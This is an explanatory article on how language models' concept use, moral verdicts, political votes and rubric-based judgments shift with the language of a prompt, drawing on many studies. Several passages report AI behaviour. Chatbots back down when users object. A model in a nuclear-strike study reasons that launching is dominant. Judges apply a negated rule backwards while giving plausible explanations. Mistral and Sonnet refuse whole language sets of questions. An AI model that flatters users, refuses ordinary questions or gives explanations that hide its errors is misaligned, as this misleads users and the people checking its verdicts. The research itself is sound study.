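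*Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (Knobe, 2019) cites 30 studies in which an unexpected pattern found in one group also appeared in another. *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (Stich and Machery, 2023) calls Knobe's picture of the research radically misleading. Part of the disagreement is about emphasis. Knobe's rejoinder, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, says that he never denied that groups differ, and that one experiment can show both a difference and a striking similarity. But a similar pattern may not be enough for someone writing a rule. Even if people in two countries attribute knowledge less often in lucky cases, the majority could still say "knows" in one country and "doesn't know" in the other.

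Something similar happened in the 24-site study when the question was simply whether Paul knew. Most participants in France and Italy said yes, while most in Britain, Brazil and South Korea said no. In the four-language study, about two thirds of Bengali speakers said yes to the plain question. Machery and colleagues suspect that the cause is the usual Bengali verb for "know", *jáná*, because speakers don't always use it to separate knowing from believing. When the other question spelled out the contrast between knowing and only seeming to know, Bengali speakers answered like speakers of the other three languages. Rules and rubrics normally use the bare verb without spelling out such contrasts.

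But different words can't explain all of this variation. The survey in Lebanon was in English, and most participants there said that Paul knew, while most people in Britain and the United States said that he didn't. The Lebanese participants were students, and many may have spoken English as a second language, so they may have understood "know" differently or differed in some other way. The form of the question can matter too. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) tested whether people require more evidence before saying that someone knows something when a mistake would have serious consequences. Across 17 populations speaking 14 languages, it found no such effect when the story fixed how much evidence the person had, but the effect appeared when participants said how much evidence the person would need.

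None of these studies asked about knowing how, so they don't contradict the ski and karaoke results. Machery and colleagues warned in their four-language study that a shared reaction to lucky beliefs doesn't prove a shared concept of knowledge. The evidence suggests that English and Japanese speakers apply "know how" differently to physical skills but judge lucky beliefs much more similarly.

### Four chatbots in 2024

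The two stories make a good test for a language model because the expected answers change in opposite directions between English and Japanese. A model that uses each language's own concept should answer no for Tom and yes for Ken in English, and the reverse in Japanese. A model that applies the English concept in Japanese would answer no for Tom and yes for Ken in both languages. A model that just answers yes more readily in Japanese would answer yes for both Tom and Ken in that language. With only one story, it would be hard to tell this tendency from a difference in concepts.

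Models may find the Japanese pattern hard to learn because they have few direct examples of it. The philosophers who ran the sentence survey also searched the internet for Japanese "know how" phrases describing a physical ability, as in "she knows how to swim", and found virtually none. Japanese speakers use a word for "can" instead. A model would have to infer the usage from other phrases, such as those about knowing how to write something, or apply the English usage.

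In 2024 researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3, Copilot and Gemini questions about knowing how. Copilot and ChatGPT-4o answered differently, and the researchers inferred that the companies behind the two chatbots had different policies. The inference has some appeal because Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so differences between their answers presumably come from someone's choices rather than from the technology they share.

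However, they need not have been choices about language. A chatbot's developer may tell it, in hidden instructions called a system prompt, to be brief or to avoid firm claims. Either instruction could change a yes to an "it depends". Copilot could also search the web, and a page about the meaning of "know how" could have changed its answer. The underlying models may also have been different versions.

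When a test involves few repetitions, chance alone can also make two chatbots appear to differ. Suppose two chatbots each answer yes 70% of the time. If a researcher asks each one three times and takes the majority answer, the two majorities will differ in about 34% of such tests. With 31 repetitions each, that falls to about 2%. The researchers ran extra trials on GPT-4o at two temperatures, but those trials don't show how much Copilot's answers vary when the same question is repeated.

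If Microsoft had a policy of training Copilot to follow each language's speakers, for example, we would expect the policy to affect colour names and other concepts as well as "know how". A published statement by the company would be better evidence. Without either kind of evidence, the gap shows that two products behaved differently, and a deliberate policy is only one possible cause.

Having a model translate the questions can distort the results in a less obvious way. Japanese normally uses "can" for physical skills, so a model translating into natural Japanese might turn "Does Tom know how to ski?" into "Can Tom ski?" The correct Japanese answer would then be no for Tom and yes for Ken, as in English. The model would appear to apply the same concept in both languages when it had answered a different question in Japanese. Mizumoto had two professional translators check the stories he gave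 to people, and a test on models needs the same precaution.

The researchers also pointed out inconsistencies to the chatbots. The chatbots' replies are weak evidence about their concepts, because chatbots often back down when a user objects, even if their first answer was right. A model that says yes for Tom in Japanese and no in English may be following both languages correctly. If it then apologises and makes the answers match, it does worse on folk-consistency. A useful control would be to raise the same objection when the answers already agree and see whether the model changes them anyway.

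### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the knowing-how test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer models may well handle Japanese better than those of 2024, but their training data may also include the experiment. Mizumoto's article prints both stories and the percentages, so a model could reproduce the Japanese answers from memory. A new test would need new stories, such as one about someone who has only read about juggling, and new human answers to them.

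The closest recent evidence comes from a very different task. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asked Claude models in several languages whether to launch a nuclear attack, using prompts that contained no moral vocabulary. In a scenario where one side was far ahead and the other could not retaliate, moral language appeared in the reasoning in 80% of the Japanese runs examined and 43% of the English ones. In English, one model reasoned that launching was the dominant strategy. In Japanese, the same model decided to hold back because it saw no reason to take on the moral burden. The researchers describe their count of moral words as exploratory.

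Newer models clearly still respond differently in English and Japanese, but this experiment doesn't test whether they apply a word to different cases in the two languages. A model could weigh the morality of a strike differently in Japanese and still apply "know how" exactly as it does in English.

Moral considerations may also affect how people use words that sound neutral. *The linguistic diversity of truth and correctness judgments* (2024) compared how English and Japanese speakers decide whether a remark is true or correct. When a remark contained a pejorative, its moral or political character influenced the Japanese speakers' judgments of whether it was correct. Many rubrics require a judge model to decide whether an answer is "correct". If the Japanese word also covers moral acceptability, a faithful translation of the rubric could change the grade of an offensive but accurate answer.

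## Do moral and political verdicts change with the language of the question?

"Wrong", "at fault" and "acceptable" are categories too, and their boundaries could differ between languages. But a moral verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to what a word covers.

Suppose a model asked in English answers that it is wrong to pay an official to speed up a permit, but asked in Hindi answers that it is acceptable. The Hindi word for "wrong" might cover fewer acts, just as *siniy* covers fewer colours than "blue". The model might apply a more lenient standard to bribery in Hindi. Or its answer might rest on an assumption that a person writing in Hindi lives somewhere permits never arrive without a payment. In that case, an English question that described such a place would get the same answer as the Hindi question.

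These explanations predict different patterns. If only a boundary moves, the model still ranks acts from worst to best in the same order, and all the changed verdicts shift in one direction. A change of opinion about bribery would move bribery up or down the ranking. If the model is guessing about the setting, describing the setting should remove most of the difference between languages.

### Nearly 1,900 dilemmas in English and Chinese

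The paternity-test story comes from a study by Li and colleagues, who collected 847 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. They took another 1,048 from a Chinese collection of moral questions and rewrote them in the same first-person style. Language models translated each set into the other language, and 13 models then judged whether each narrator had acted wrongly.

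Li and colleagues set the reasoning language with an instruction such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". Nine of the 13 models judged the dilemmas in all four pairings of input language and reasoning language. Of the other four models, two failed to reason in Chinese when instructed to, and two produce no separate reasoning.

They measured each effect by the share of narrators that a model blames. If Y(input, reasoning) is that share, the two effects are:

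reasoning effect = ½ × ( |Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)| )

input effect = ½ × ( |Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(EN, CN)| )

Each term changes one language and keeps the other fixed. The vertical bars drop the minus signs, so that a shift towards blame and a shift towards leniency don't cancel out. Ernie 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, blamed these shares of the Reddit narrators:

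| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **English story** | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| **Chinese story** | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Ernie's reasoning effect is therefore (21.2 + 26.5) / 2, or about 24 points, and its input effect is (2.5 + 2.8) / 2, or about 3 points. Ernie is an extreme case; for Claude Sonnet 4, the effects were about 2 and 3 points. On average across the nine models, the reasoning language moved the share by 7.2 points and the input language by 3.5. The averages were almost the same for the Chinese-origin dilemmas, at 6.9 and 3.3. Models were generally more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese.

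The rates printed for individual models don't quite match these averages. Applying the formulas to them gives about 11 and 7 points for the Reddit stories. Some of the printed rates are probably misprints, since Grok's rate moves by 19 points in a comparison where only 12% of its verdicts changed. Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment on eight models using Google's translations and got 7.8 and 3.4 points, which supports the published averages.

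A net shift of 7.2 points can involve changes to more than 7.2% of verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Claude blamed 42.7% of Reddit narrators when everything was in English and 44.8% when everything was in Chinese, yet 15.6% of its verdicts were different. On the Reddit stories, changing only the reasoning language altered about 18% of verdicts on average, and so did changing only the input language. On the Chinese-origin stories, the figures were 13% for the reasoning language and 16% for the input language. The reasoning language had twice the effect of the input language on how severe the models were overall, without changing twice as many verdicts, because the changes caused by the input language went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

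Random changes would cancel out too. Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, at temperature 0, so there is no repeat baseline.

It is also uncertain whether the language of the reasoning caused the larger effect. When instructed to reason in English about stories presented in Chinese, Ernie did so for 37% of the Reddit stories and none of the Chinese-origin ones. Yet the instruction raised the share of narrators it blamed in the Chinese-origin stories from 31.5% to 43.6%. Ernie presumably reasoned in Chinese both times, so something else must have made it harsher, perhaps the sentence telling it that it was a native English speaker. Among the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect was 3.5.

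### Did the boundary of "wrong" move?

To see what changed, Li and colleagues had five models score each story for how much its narrator relied on considerations such as care, equality, loyalty and authority. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's verdicts from those scores, with a weight for each consideration and a baseline for the model's overall severity.

The weights kept much the same order across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but the baselines moved. With every score at zero, the formula gives Ernie about a 55% chance of blaming the narrator of an English story when it reasons in English and 33% when it reasons in Chinese. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep the same priorities and apply them more leniently, which is roughly what a moved boundary would produce.

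The models received the same English question in all four conditions, so no translator had to choose a Chinese word for "wrong". A difference between the English and Chinese words is therefore not an obvious cause, although a model reasoning in Chinese may have translated the term itself.

A moved boundary between blame and acquittal can't explain all the changes either. When models switched from English to Chinese reasoning about the same Reddit story, 68% of the verdicts that changed went from blame to acquittal, but 32% went the other way. Noise in close cases may account for some of these. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, found that instability is concentrated in cases near the boundary, and that changing whether the model gives its explanation before or after the verdict can be enough to change who gets the blame.

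Some of the models' explanations suggest that they guessed the story's setting from the language. In one Reddit story, a couple who have lost their apartment are staying with the wife's sister, who asks them not to shower together. The model condemned the sister when everything was in English but supported her when everything was in Chinese. One reason it gave for supporting her was that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture, though nothing in the story places it in China. In the paternity-test story, the explanations emphasized equality in English and loyalty in Chinese, which looks more like a change of opinion. Li and colleagues chose their detailed examples because they showed large shifts, so these explanations may not be typical.

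In a small follow-up, they told three models to answer in Chinese but apply the ethical principles they would use in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen and from 12% to 8% for Claude. The test used only 30 stories, so each drop amounts to between one and four verdicts.

The experiment covers only one pair of languages, so it can't show whether the leniency is specific to Chinese or would also appear in Arabic or Hindi. It also controls only the model's written reasoning, and why that would affect the verdict depends on what happens inside the model. Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long in characters, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but the models may also have deliberated less.

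Li and colleagues had human verdicts for each set of dilemmas, but speakers of both languages did not judge the same stories. Their results are therefore evidence about cross-lingual consistency, not folk-consistency. If Chinese readers would also be more lenient about the Reddit stories, some of the changes in verdict would be correct by the standard of ordinary speakers.

### Swiss referendums in four languages

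Translation is less of a concern with Swiss referendums, because the government publishes the official booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Barmettler gave models the booklet's summary of each of 48 proposals in all four languages and had them vote yes or no. Only the titles and dates stayed in German throughout.

| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same vote in every language |
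|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

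Mistral's figures are misleading because it refused to answer 20 of the 48 Romansh questions (42%). It voted yes on 82% of the 28 it did answer. If it had voted no on the other 20, its share of yes votes would have been 48%, still far above the 17% in German.

The refusals also make Mistral look more consistent than it was. Barmettler dropped refusals before comparing languages, so a proposal that Mistral refused to vote on in Romansh counts as consistent if the other three votes agree. Mistral voted yes on 23 proposals and no on 5 in Romansh, but yes on only 8 in German. The two languages can match on at most 8 yes votes and 5 no votes, so Mistral gave the same vote in all four languages on at most 13 of the 48 proposals, or 27%.

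Qwen and Grok have the same consistency score, but Grok votes no so often that its four votes would match about 61% of the time by chance, compared with about 12% for Qwen. After correcting for chance, Qwen scores 0.81 and Grok scores 0.57.

GPT-5.4's near-perfect consistency may be partly due to memorization. When asked in German, it matched the real result on 47 of the 48 proposals, and a model that has memorized the results will tend to repeat them in any language. Barmettler found that Command A and Llama did not do significantly worse on the eight votes held after their release, but that doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 relied on memorized results.

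French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently, especially on welfare, the army and relations with the European Union. Barmettler tested whether the models' French and German votes differed most on the proposals that divided the two communities, as they should have if the models had learned each community's politics. The correlation was −0.23 and not statistically significant, but the test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

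A vote on a proposal is an opinion about it, so these results provide little evidence about which cases a word covers. Mistral's different votes in Romansh may reflect different opinions, but they may also reflect poor comprehension of a language with only about 60,000 regular speakers.

### Sensitive topics and political leanings

In March 2026 a researcher asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to score sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society. The researcher used four languages and collected 20 answers for each combination of model, language and topic. Scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion were generally lower in Arabic, and those for Islam, Christianity and religion in general were higher. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech varied less between languages. Averaged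 over topics, the standard deviation between languages was 6 to 7 points for GPT-5.4 and Opus and about 4 for the two smaller models, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Sonnet refused all 20 times in Hindi, where the other models gave scores. With 20 repeats, the larger shifts are unlikely to be noise. The researcher had no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether the scores match what Arabic speakers think. The shifts look more like changes of opinion than a general change in severity, because each topic moved by a different amount and some moved in opposite directions.

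In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) measured political leanings in free writing. They had 11 models write supportive, opposing and neutral passages on each of 14 topics in 16 languages. For each model, language and topic, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish supportive from opposing passages, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between the two. The neutral passages' positions on this scale often differed between languages.

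Differences between differently worded prompts on the same topic in the same language accounted for 88% of the variation. Of the remaining 12%, language accounted for nearly two thirds and the choice of model for about an eighth. No language's answers leaned the same way on every topic.

Amayuelas and colleagues also measured how much a synonym matters. After a correction for noise, replacing a word such as "about" with "regarding" moved the neutral passages by 0.16 units on average, changing the language moved them by 0.28, and changing the model moved them by 0.09. Language has a larger effect than a synonym, but the translator's choices still matter. All the models received the same translated phrases, which may be one reason they shifted in similar ways.

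*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models political personas and a multiple-choice questionnaire in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved a persona by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass, which plots economic and social views on two axes. The personas usually kept their order, so a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to other left-wing libertarians than to right-wing authoritarians. Li and colleagues also found that answers to their dilemmas shifted while the larger pattern held.

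### Do models follow the moral views of each country?

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared models' moral choices with those of people in different countries. The human data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that had collected about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers translated 460 such dilemmas into 107 languages with Google Translate and gave them to 19 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

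For each language, the researchers measured six preferences, including how often a model spared the young over the old, humans over pets, and more lives over fewer. They measured the distance between the model's preferences and people's, where 0 is a perfect match and about 2.45 is the maximum. Llama 3.1 70B, the closest match overall, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish.

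All the models' preferences varied between languages, but most models showed no clear link between how far their preferences were from people's and how many speakers a language has. That is only weak evidence against an effect of training data, because a language can have many speakers but little text online. Some of the variation also came from wording. When Jin and colleagues gave two Llama models five paraphrases of each dilemma in 14 languages, at least four of the five answers agreed in 76% of cases.

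The World Values Survey and its European counterpart allow a more direct comparison. They ask people in many countries how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 13 of these questions in the survey languages, ten times each. For countries surveyed in several languages, they weighted the model's answers by each language's share of interviews.

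The answers varied between languages, but the variation didn't reproduce the differences between countries. GPT-4o mini came closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. Its answers also made Western countries and the rest of the world look more alike than they are.

The mismatch depended on the subject. The model condemned tax cheating, bribery and fare dodging almost equally in every language, and more strongly than most populations do. On divorce, abortion, euthanasia and homosexuality, its answers stayed within a narrow range typical of Western countries. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether this made the model stricter or more permissive than people elsewhere.)

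The model's answers about political violence varied more than people's did. Populations almost everywhere reject it, but in some languages the model rated it moderately acceptable. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on how the model interprets "political violence". If the model associated the phrase with a scuffle at a protest in one language and an assassination in another, the boundary of the concept would be shifting between languages, but they didn't test which acts the model associated with the phrase.

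Twelve of the countries and territories, from Mexico to Uruguay, were surveyed entirely in Spanish, so GPT-4o mini's scores for them are identical. No model that answers by language alone could reproduce the differences between them. GPT-4o mini is also an older, small model, and newer ones may do better. But Amayuelas and colleagues tested models from 2025 and 2026 and also found that they matched cultural values no better than chance.

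### Is the model guessing where the user lives?

If a model uses the language of a question to fill in missing facts, its answers should differ more between languages when the question leaves those facts out. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested this with six models in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. The models rated how acceptable acts were, from 1 to 5, in stories where the answer depends on whether public institutions work. One version of each story stated that the institution had failed, and the other left this open. Control stories dealt with private matters such as deceiving a friend.

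Ratings varied more between languages in the open stories than in the controls, but the stories that stated the facts did not show significantly more variation than the controls. That fits the idea of a guess, but the direct comparison between the two versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The differences were also small. Even in the open story where languages differed most, the standard deviation between them was 0.34 on the five-point scale.

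Powdthavee also checked whether answers differed more between languages whose countries differed more in corruption, rule of law and press freedom. In the open stories, the correlation was 0.16 and not significant. It rose to 0.52 without Chinese, but Powdthavee excluded Chinese only after seeing the results. He thinks safety training makes models answer alike in every language when a prompt names corruption or bribery openly. But the answers may be alike simply because a model has less to guess when the story supplies the facts.

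Another approach is to tell the model where the user lives. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared answers in English and in the user's own language when both prompts stated the same country. If the language were only a clue to the country, the answers should have matched. On average, they were still less individualist in the user's own language (p = 0.017), but the effect varied by model. Claude became more collectivist in the user's language, Gemini tended to associate it with greater personal autonomy, and another model followed the stated country whatever the language.

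Giving the model a persona doesn't reliably remove the differences either. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models answered a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, both as themselves and as supporters of five Argentine political currents, such as Peronism and libertarianism. Mistral Large's answers shifted clearly between languages, but not when it had a persona. Qwen-2.5's answers shifted clearly only with some of the personas. A guess about the speaker's politics based on the language might explain Mistral's shifts, but not Qwen's, because those appeared when the persona already specified whose politics to express.

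## Does a written rule get the same verdict when it is translated?

In the dilemmas and referendums, each model chose its own standard. A written rule supplies the standard, but a model may still apply it differently in different languages. Rules often contain negations, conditions and exceptions, and misreading one can reverse the verdict.

This question matters to any company that runs a service in a language other than English. The company will usually write its rubric in that language, because the staff who maintain the rubric have to read it, but the judge model was probably trained on far more English text.

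### One criterion in four wordings

Han and Kim tested this with 12 criteria for how a counsellor should behave in a support conversation. They worded each criterion in four ways. In simplified form, the versions of one criterion are:

| Structure | Rule |
|---|---|
| Affirmative | The counsellor ends with a summary. |
| Negated | The counsellor does not end without giving a summary. |
| Conditional | If the client has not declined a summary, the counsellor ends with one. |
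| Exception | The counsellor ends with a summary. This does not apply if the client has declined one. |

The first two rules mean the same thing, and so do the last two. If a model gives different verdicts on a conversation under two rules with the same meaning, at least one verdict should be wrong, and we can tell this without an answer key. There were 96 rules in all, counting the Korean and English versions separately. The models could answer "met", "violated" or "not applicable".

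The test used 60 support conversations, translated from English into Korean, and 144 short constructed cases, 12 for each criterion. Within each set of 12, the counsellor's words stayed the same and one sentence from the client changed. For example, the client might say nothing about a summary, decline one outright, or only hint that there is no need for one. Six low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged the conversations and cases, and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 served as a reference. The instructions to the judge were always in the same language as the rule.

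### Agreement between models and flips within a model

The study measured whether different models agree with each other under the same rubric, and whether a single model keeps its verdict when the rubric is translated. These two kinds of consistency are easy to confuse. If translating a rule made all six models change the same verdicts, they would agree with each other as much as before, but each would be inconsistent across languages.

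Models from different companies agreed less under Korean rubrics. When judging Korean conversations, their average kappa was 0.687 with Korean rubrics and 0.745 with English ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.045 to 0.072. In the constructed cases the gap was wider, and it depended heavily on how the rule was worded:

| Rubric | Affirmative | Negated | Conditional | Exception |
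|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| English | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Across the whole study, the odds that two models disagreed were 5.6 times as high for the three more complicated structures as for affirmative rules. Models from the same company agreed with each other no more than models from different companies did.

A single model's verdict flipped with the language of the rubric in 10.8% of cases for affirmative rules and 15.0–15.7% for the other structures. Some of those flips would have happened even if the same request had been repeated in the same language. Han and Kim repeated requests on 36 of the constructed cases and reported the agreement between runs as Fleiss' kappa, which puts an upper limit on how often repeats differ. With three possible verdicts, chance agreement is at least one third, so the share of repeats that differ is at most two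 thirds of (1 − kappa).

| Model | Language flips | Repeats that differ, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15.4% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.9% | 17.5% |

Noise could therefore explain most of the flips by GPT-5.4 nano, but only about a quarter of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two Gemini models.

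Rewording a rule without translating it changed the models' verdicts about as often as translating it did. Verdicts differed between the affirmative and negated wordings in 14.1% of cases in Korean and 12.1% in English, and between the conditional and exception wordings in 14.9% and 11.0%. So translating a rubric carries roughly the same risk as rephrasing one of its requirements as a double negative.

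Not all of these changes are clear errors. If a client declines a summary, the rule is irrelevant, and a model might reasonably answer "met" under the conditional wording and "not applicable" under the exception wording. One pair of rules is not quite equivalent. A counsellor who neither asks a question nor gives advice arguably breaks the rule "ask a question before giving advice" but keeps the rule "don't give advice without having asked a question". The gap between Korean and English doesn't depend on such cases, since it was still 0.057 when Han and Kim counted "not applicable" as "met".

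### A summary that counted as a violation

Most of the trouble with negated Korean rules came from five of the 12 criteria. The worst was the criterion on closing summaries, where agreement between the models was at chance level in Korean (a kappa of −0.05) but 0.58 in English. Each figure rests on only 12 cases, so the figures are better evidence of which criteria caused trouble than of how much they caused.

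In one case, the counsellor's last turn summarised the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "met" under the affirmative rule in both English and Korean, and under the negated rule in English. Under the negated rule in Korean, it answered "violated" and cited that summary as the reason. The model found the right evidence but applied the rule backwards, as if the rule banned summaries.

This mistake was common. For the summary criterion, the verdict changed between the affirmative and negated wordings in Korean but not in English for 25 combinations of model and case. In 23 of them, the verdict under the negated Korean rule was the opposite of the other three.

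The grammar may be part of the reason. The English rule contains one "not" and one "without", while the Korean rule uses the same negative verb twice, roughly "in a state of not having summarised, does not finish". A model that misses one negative would treat the rule as a ban on summaries. Han and Kim did not test this explanation.

Whatever caused the error, the model's concept of a summary was the same in both languages. It recognised the summary each time, so better knowledge of the Korean word would not have helped. A supervisor who read only the model's explanation would have missed the error, because the explanation described the conversation correctly.

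### Exceptions that a client only hints at

In 36 of the constructed cases, the client implies the exception without stating it. Suppose a rule says that a counsellor must ask a question before giving advice, unless the client has asked for advice. The client says, "I wish somebody would just tell me what to do," and the counsellor gives advice immediately. Taken literally, the client's words are not a request, so the counsellor has broken the rule. But the person who wrote the rule would probably say the exception applies.

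The models differed greatly in how literally they read such cases. GPT-5.4 nano followed the literal reading in 88% of its verdicts with Korean rubrics and 92% with English ones, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 43% and 47%. For five of the six models, the figure differed by four points or less between languages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception. It was more literal in Korean (78%) than in English (65%), even though it had the fewest verdicts flip between languages overall.

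These cases are probably borderline for people as well. The "intended" reading is the item writer's own, and nobody asked Korean or English speakers which reading they would choose. If Korean speakers also read exceptions more literally, Sonnet's shift would be an example of folk-consistency.

### Explanations, examples and a stronger model

Asking for a one-sentence explanation before the verdict made the models agree more in both languages. On the cases that allow a direct comparison, kappa rose from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean rubrics and from 0.71 to 0.78 with English ones, so the gap between the languages hardly changed.

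Adding examples did not close the gap between Korean and English either. Han and Kim gave the models one example that satisfied each criterion and one that violated it. For negated rules in the constructed cases, kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.56 in Korean and from 0.78 to 0.85 in English.

Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than the six cheaper models. On the constructed cases, it changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated wordings in 3.5% of cases in Korean and never in English. Between the conditional and exception wordings, it never changed its verdict in Korean and did so in 2.2% of cases in English. The cheaper models' rates in Korean ranged from 3.8% to 24.3% across both pairs of wordings. Applying a rule backwards therefore looks like a weakness of cheap models, or of models that don't reason before answering. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because Opus reasoned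 before answering while the cheaper models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest level. The Opus figures also measure only rewording within a language, and a model that gives the same verdict when a rule is reworded could still change it when the rule is translated.

### No human verdicts

The study has no human labels, so more agreement under English rubrics doesn't show that the English verdicts were more accurate. We also don't know whether Korean speakers would themselves have trouble with some of the double negatives.

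Claude also drafted the rules, the constructed cases and the Korean translations of the conversations, and no person checked them before the experiment. Two of the six judges were Claude models, which could have had an advantage with text from a related model. Han and Kim recalculated agreement without those two judges, and the gap widened, with agreement at 0.645 in Korean and 0.731 in English. Such an advantage therefore did not cause the gap, but unnatural Korean could still contribute to it. If Claude writes less natural rules in Korean than in English, a rubric written by a Korean professional might produce fewer disagreements.

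To check the wording, two models translated the rules back into the other language. GPT-5.4 nano got the meaning of three rules wrong. All three were negated, and two were originally in English, so the model made errors with negated rules from both languages.

### Changing the answer's language instead of the rule's

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran roughly the reverse experiment, keeping the instructions in English and changing the language of the case. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, judged answers to questions, maths solutions, translations, summaries and conversations in a total of 25 languages. Here Fleiss' kappa treats each language as a separate rater, so it measures how consistently one model gives the same case the same verdict across languages.

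Fu and Liu report an average of about 0.3, but their values for individual models and tasks average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.687 and 0.745 in the Korean study, which measured agreement between models.

These low kappa values also overstate the disagreement. The models judged only reference answers, so a good judge should have said "correct" almost every time. When nearly all verdicts are the same, a few mistakes can bring kappa close to zero. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, also scored reference answers and warn that kappa collapsed in their data for this reason.

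The published figures allow a check. The share of answers that a model accepted gives the chance agreement, and combining that with kappa gives the share of verdicts that differ between two languages on average:

| Model and task | Reference answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Verdicts that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | about 4% |
| Llama 3.3, question answering | 79.0% | 0.07 | about 31% |
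| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | about 21% |

GPT-4o has by far the highest kappa of the three models, but its verdicts changed about five times as often as GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 rejected very few answers, but mostly different ones in each language. Llama's kappa is low because its verdicts often changed between languages.

Agreement with the English verdicts was generally higher for European languages such as Spanish and German than for languages with less training text. In the most extreme case, Llama's verdicts on maths solutions in Telugu matched its English verdicts no better than chance. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones in the same family. As in the Korean study, asking for an explanation helped. On graded question answering, it raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.25 to 0.32, while spelling out what each grade meant lowered it to 0.22. Fu and Liu did not repeat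 identical requests, so some of the inconsistency may be noise.

### Is English the better language for a rubric?

Checking whether English rubrics give more accurate verdicts requires scores to compare the verdicts with. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, had such scores for answers in English, Spanish and Basque. They trained small models as judges, either with everything in the language of the answer or with only the task and answer in that language and the rubric and judge's instructions in English.

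English rubrics gave better results when the test resembled the training material. When the test rubrics were in English, judges trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated material. But the reference scores came from GPT-4o, which had written each answer to fit a particular grade.

The second test used 2,000 human-scored answers that were less like the training material, and the advantage of English rubrics mostly disappeared. Correlations with the human scores were similar for most combinations of training and test language, and judges trained with English rubrics gave too many of the highest and lowest scores. English rubrics may therefore help a specially trained judge only on material similar to what it was trained on.

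The language of the answer still matters when the rubric is in English. On the first test, GPT-5.2 used only English rubrics and had no special training for the task. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.84 for English answers, 0.82 for Spanish and 0.70 for Basque.

*Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) studied more technical rules. Its judges checked whether AI coding agents had met 365 requirements across 55 software projects, such as loading the right data or reporting a particular measure of accuracy. The code stayed the same across languages, and native speakers reviewed the translated requirements and instructions.

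| Judge | English | Arabic | Turkish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 26.2% | 40.5% | 41.5% | 44.0% |
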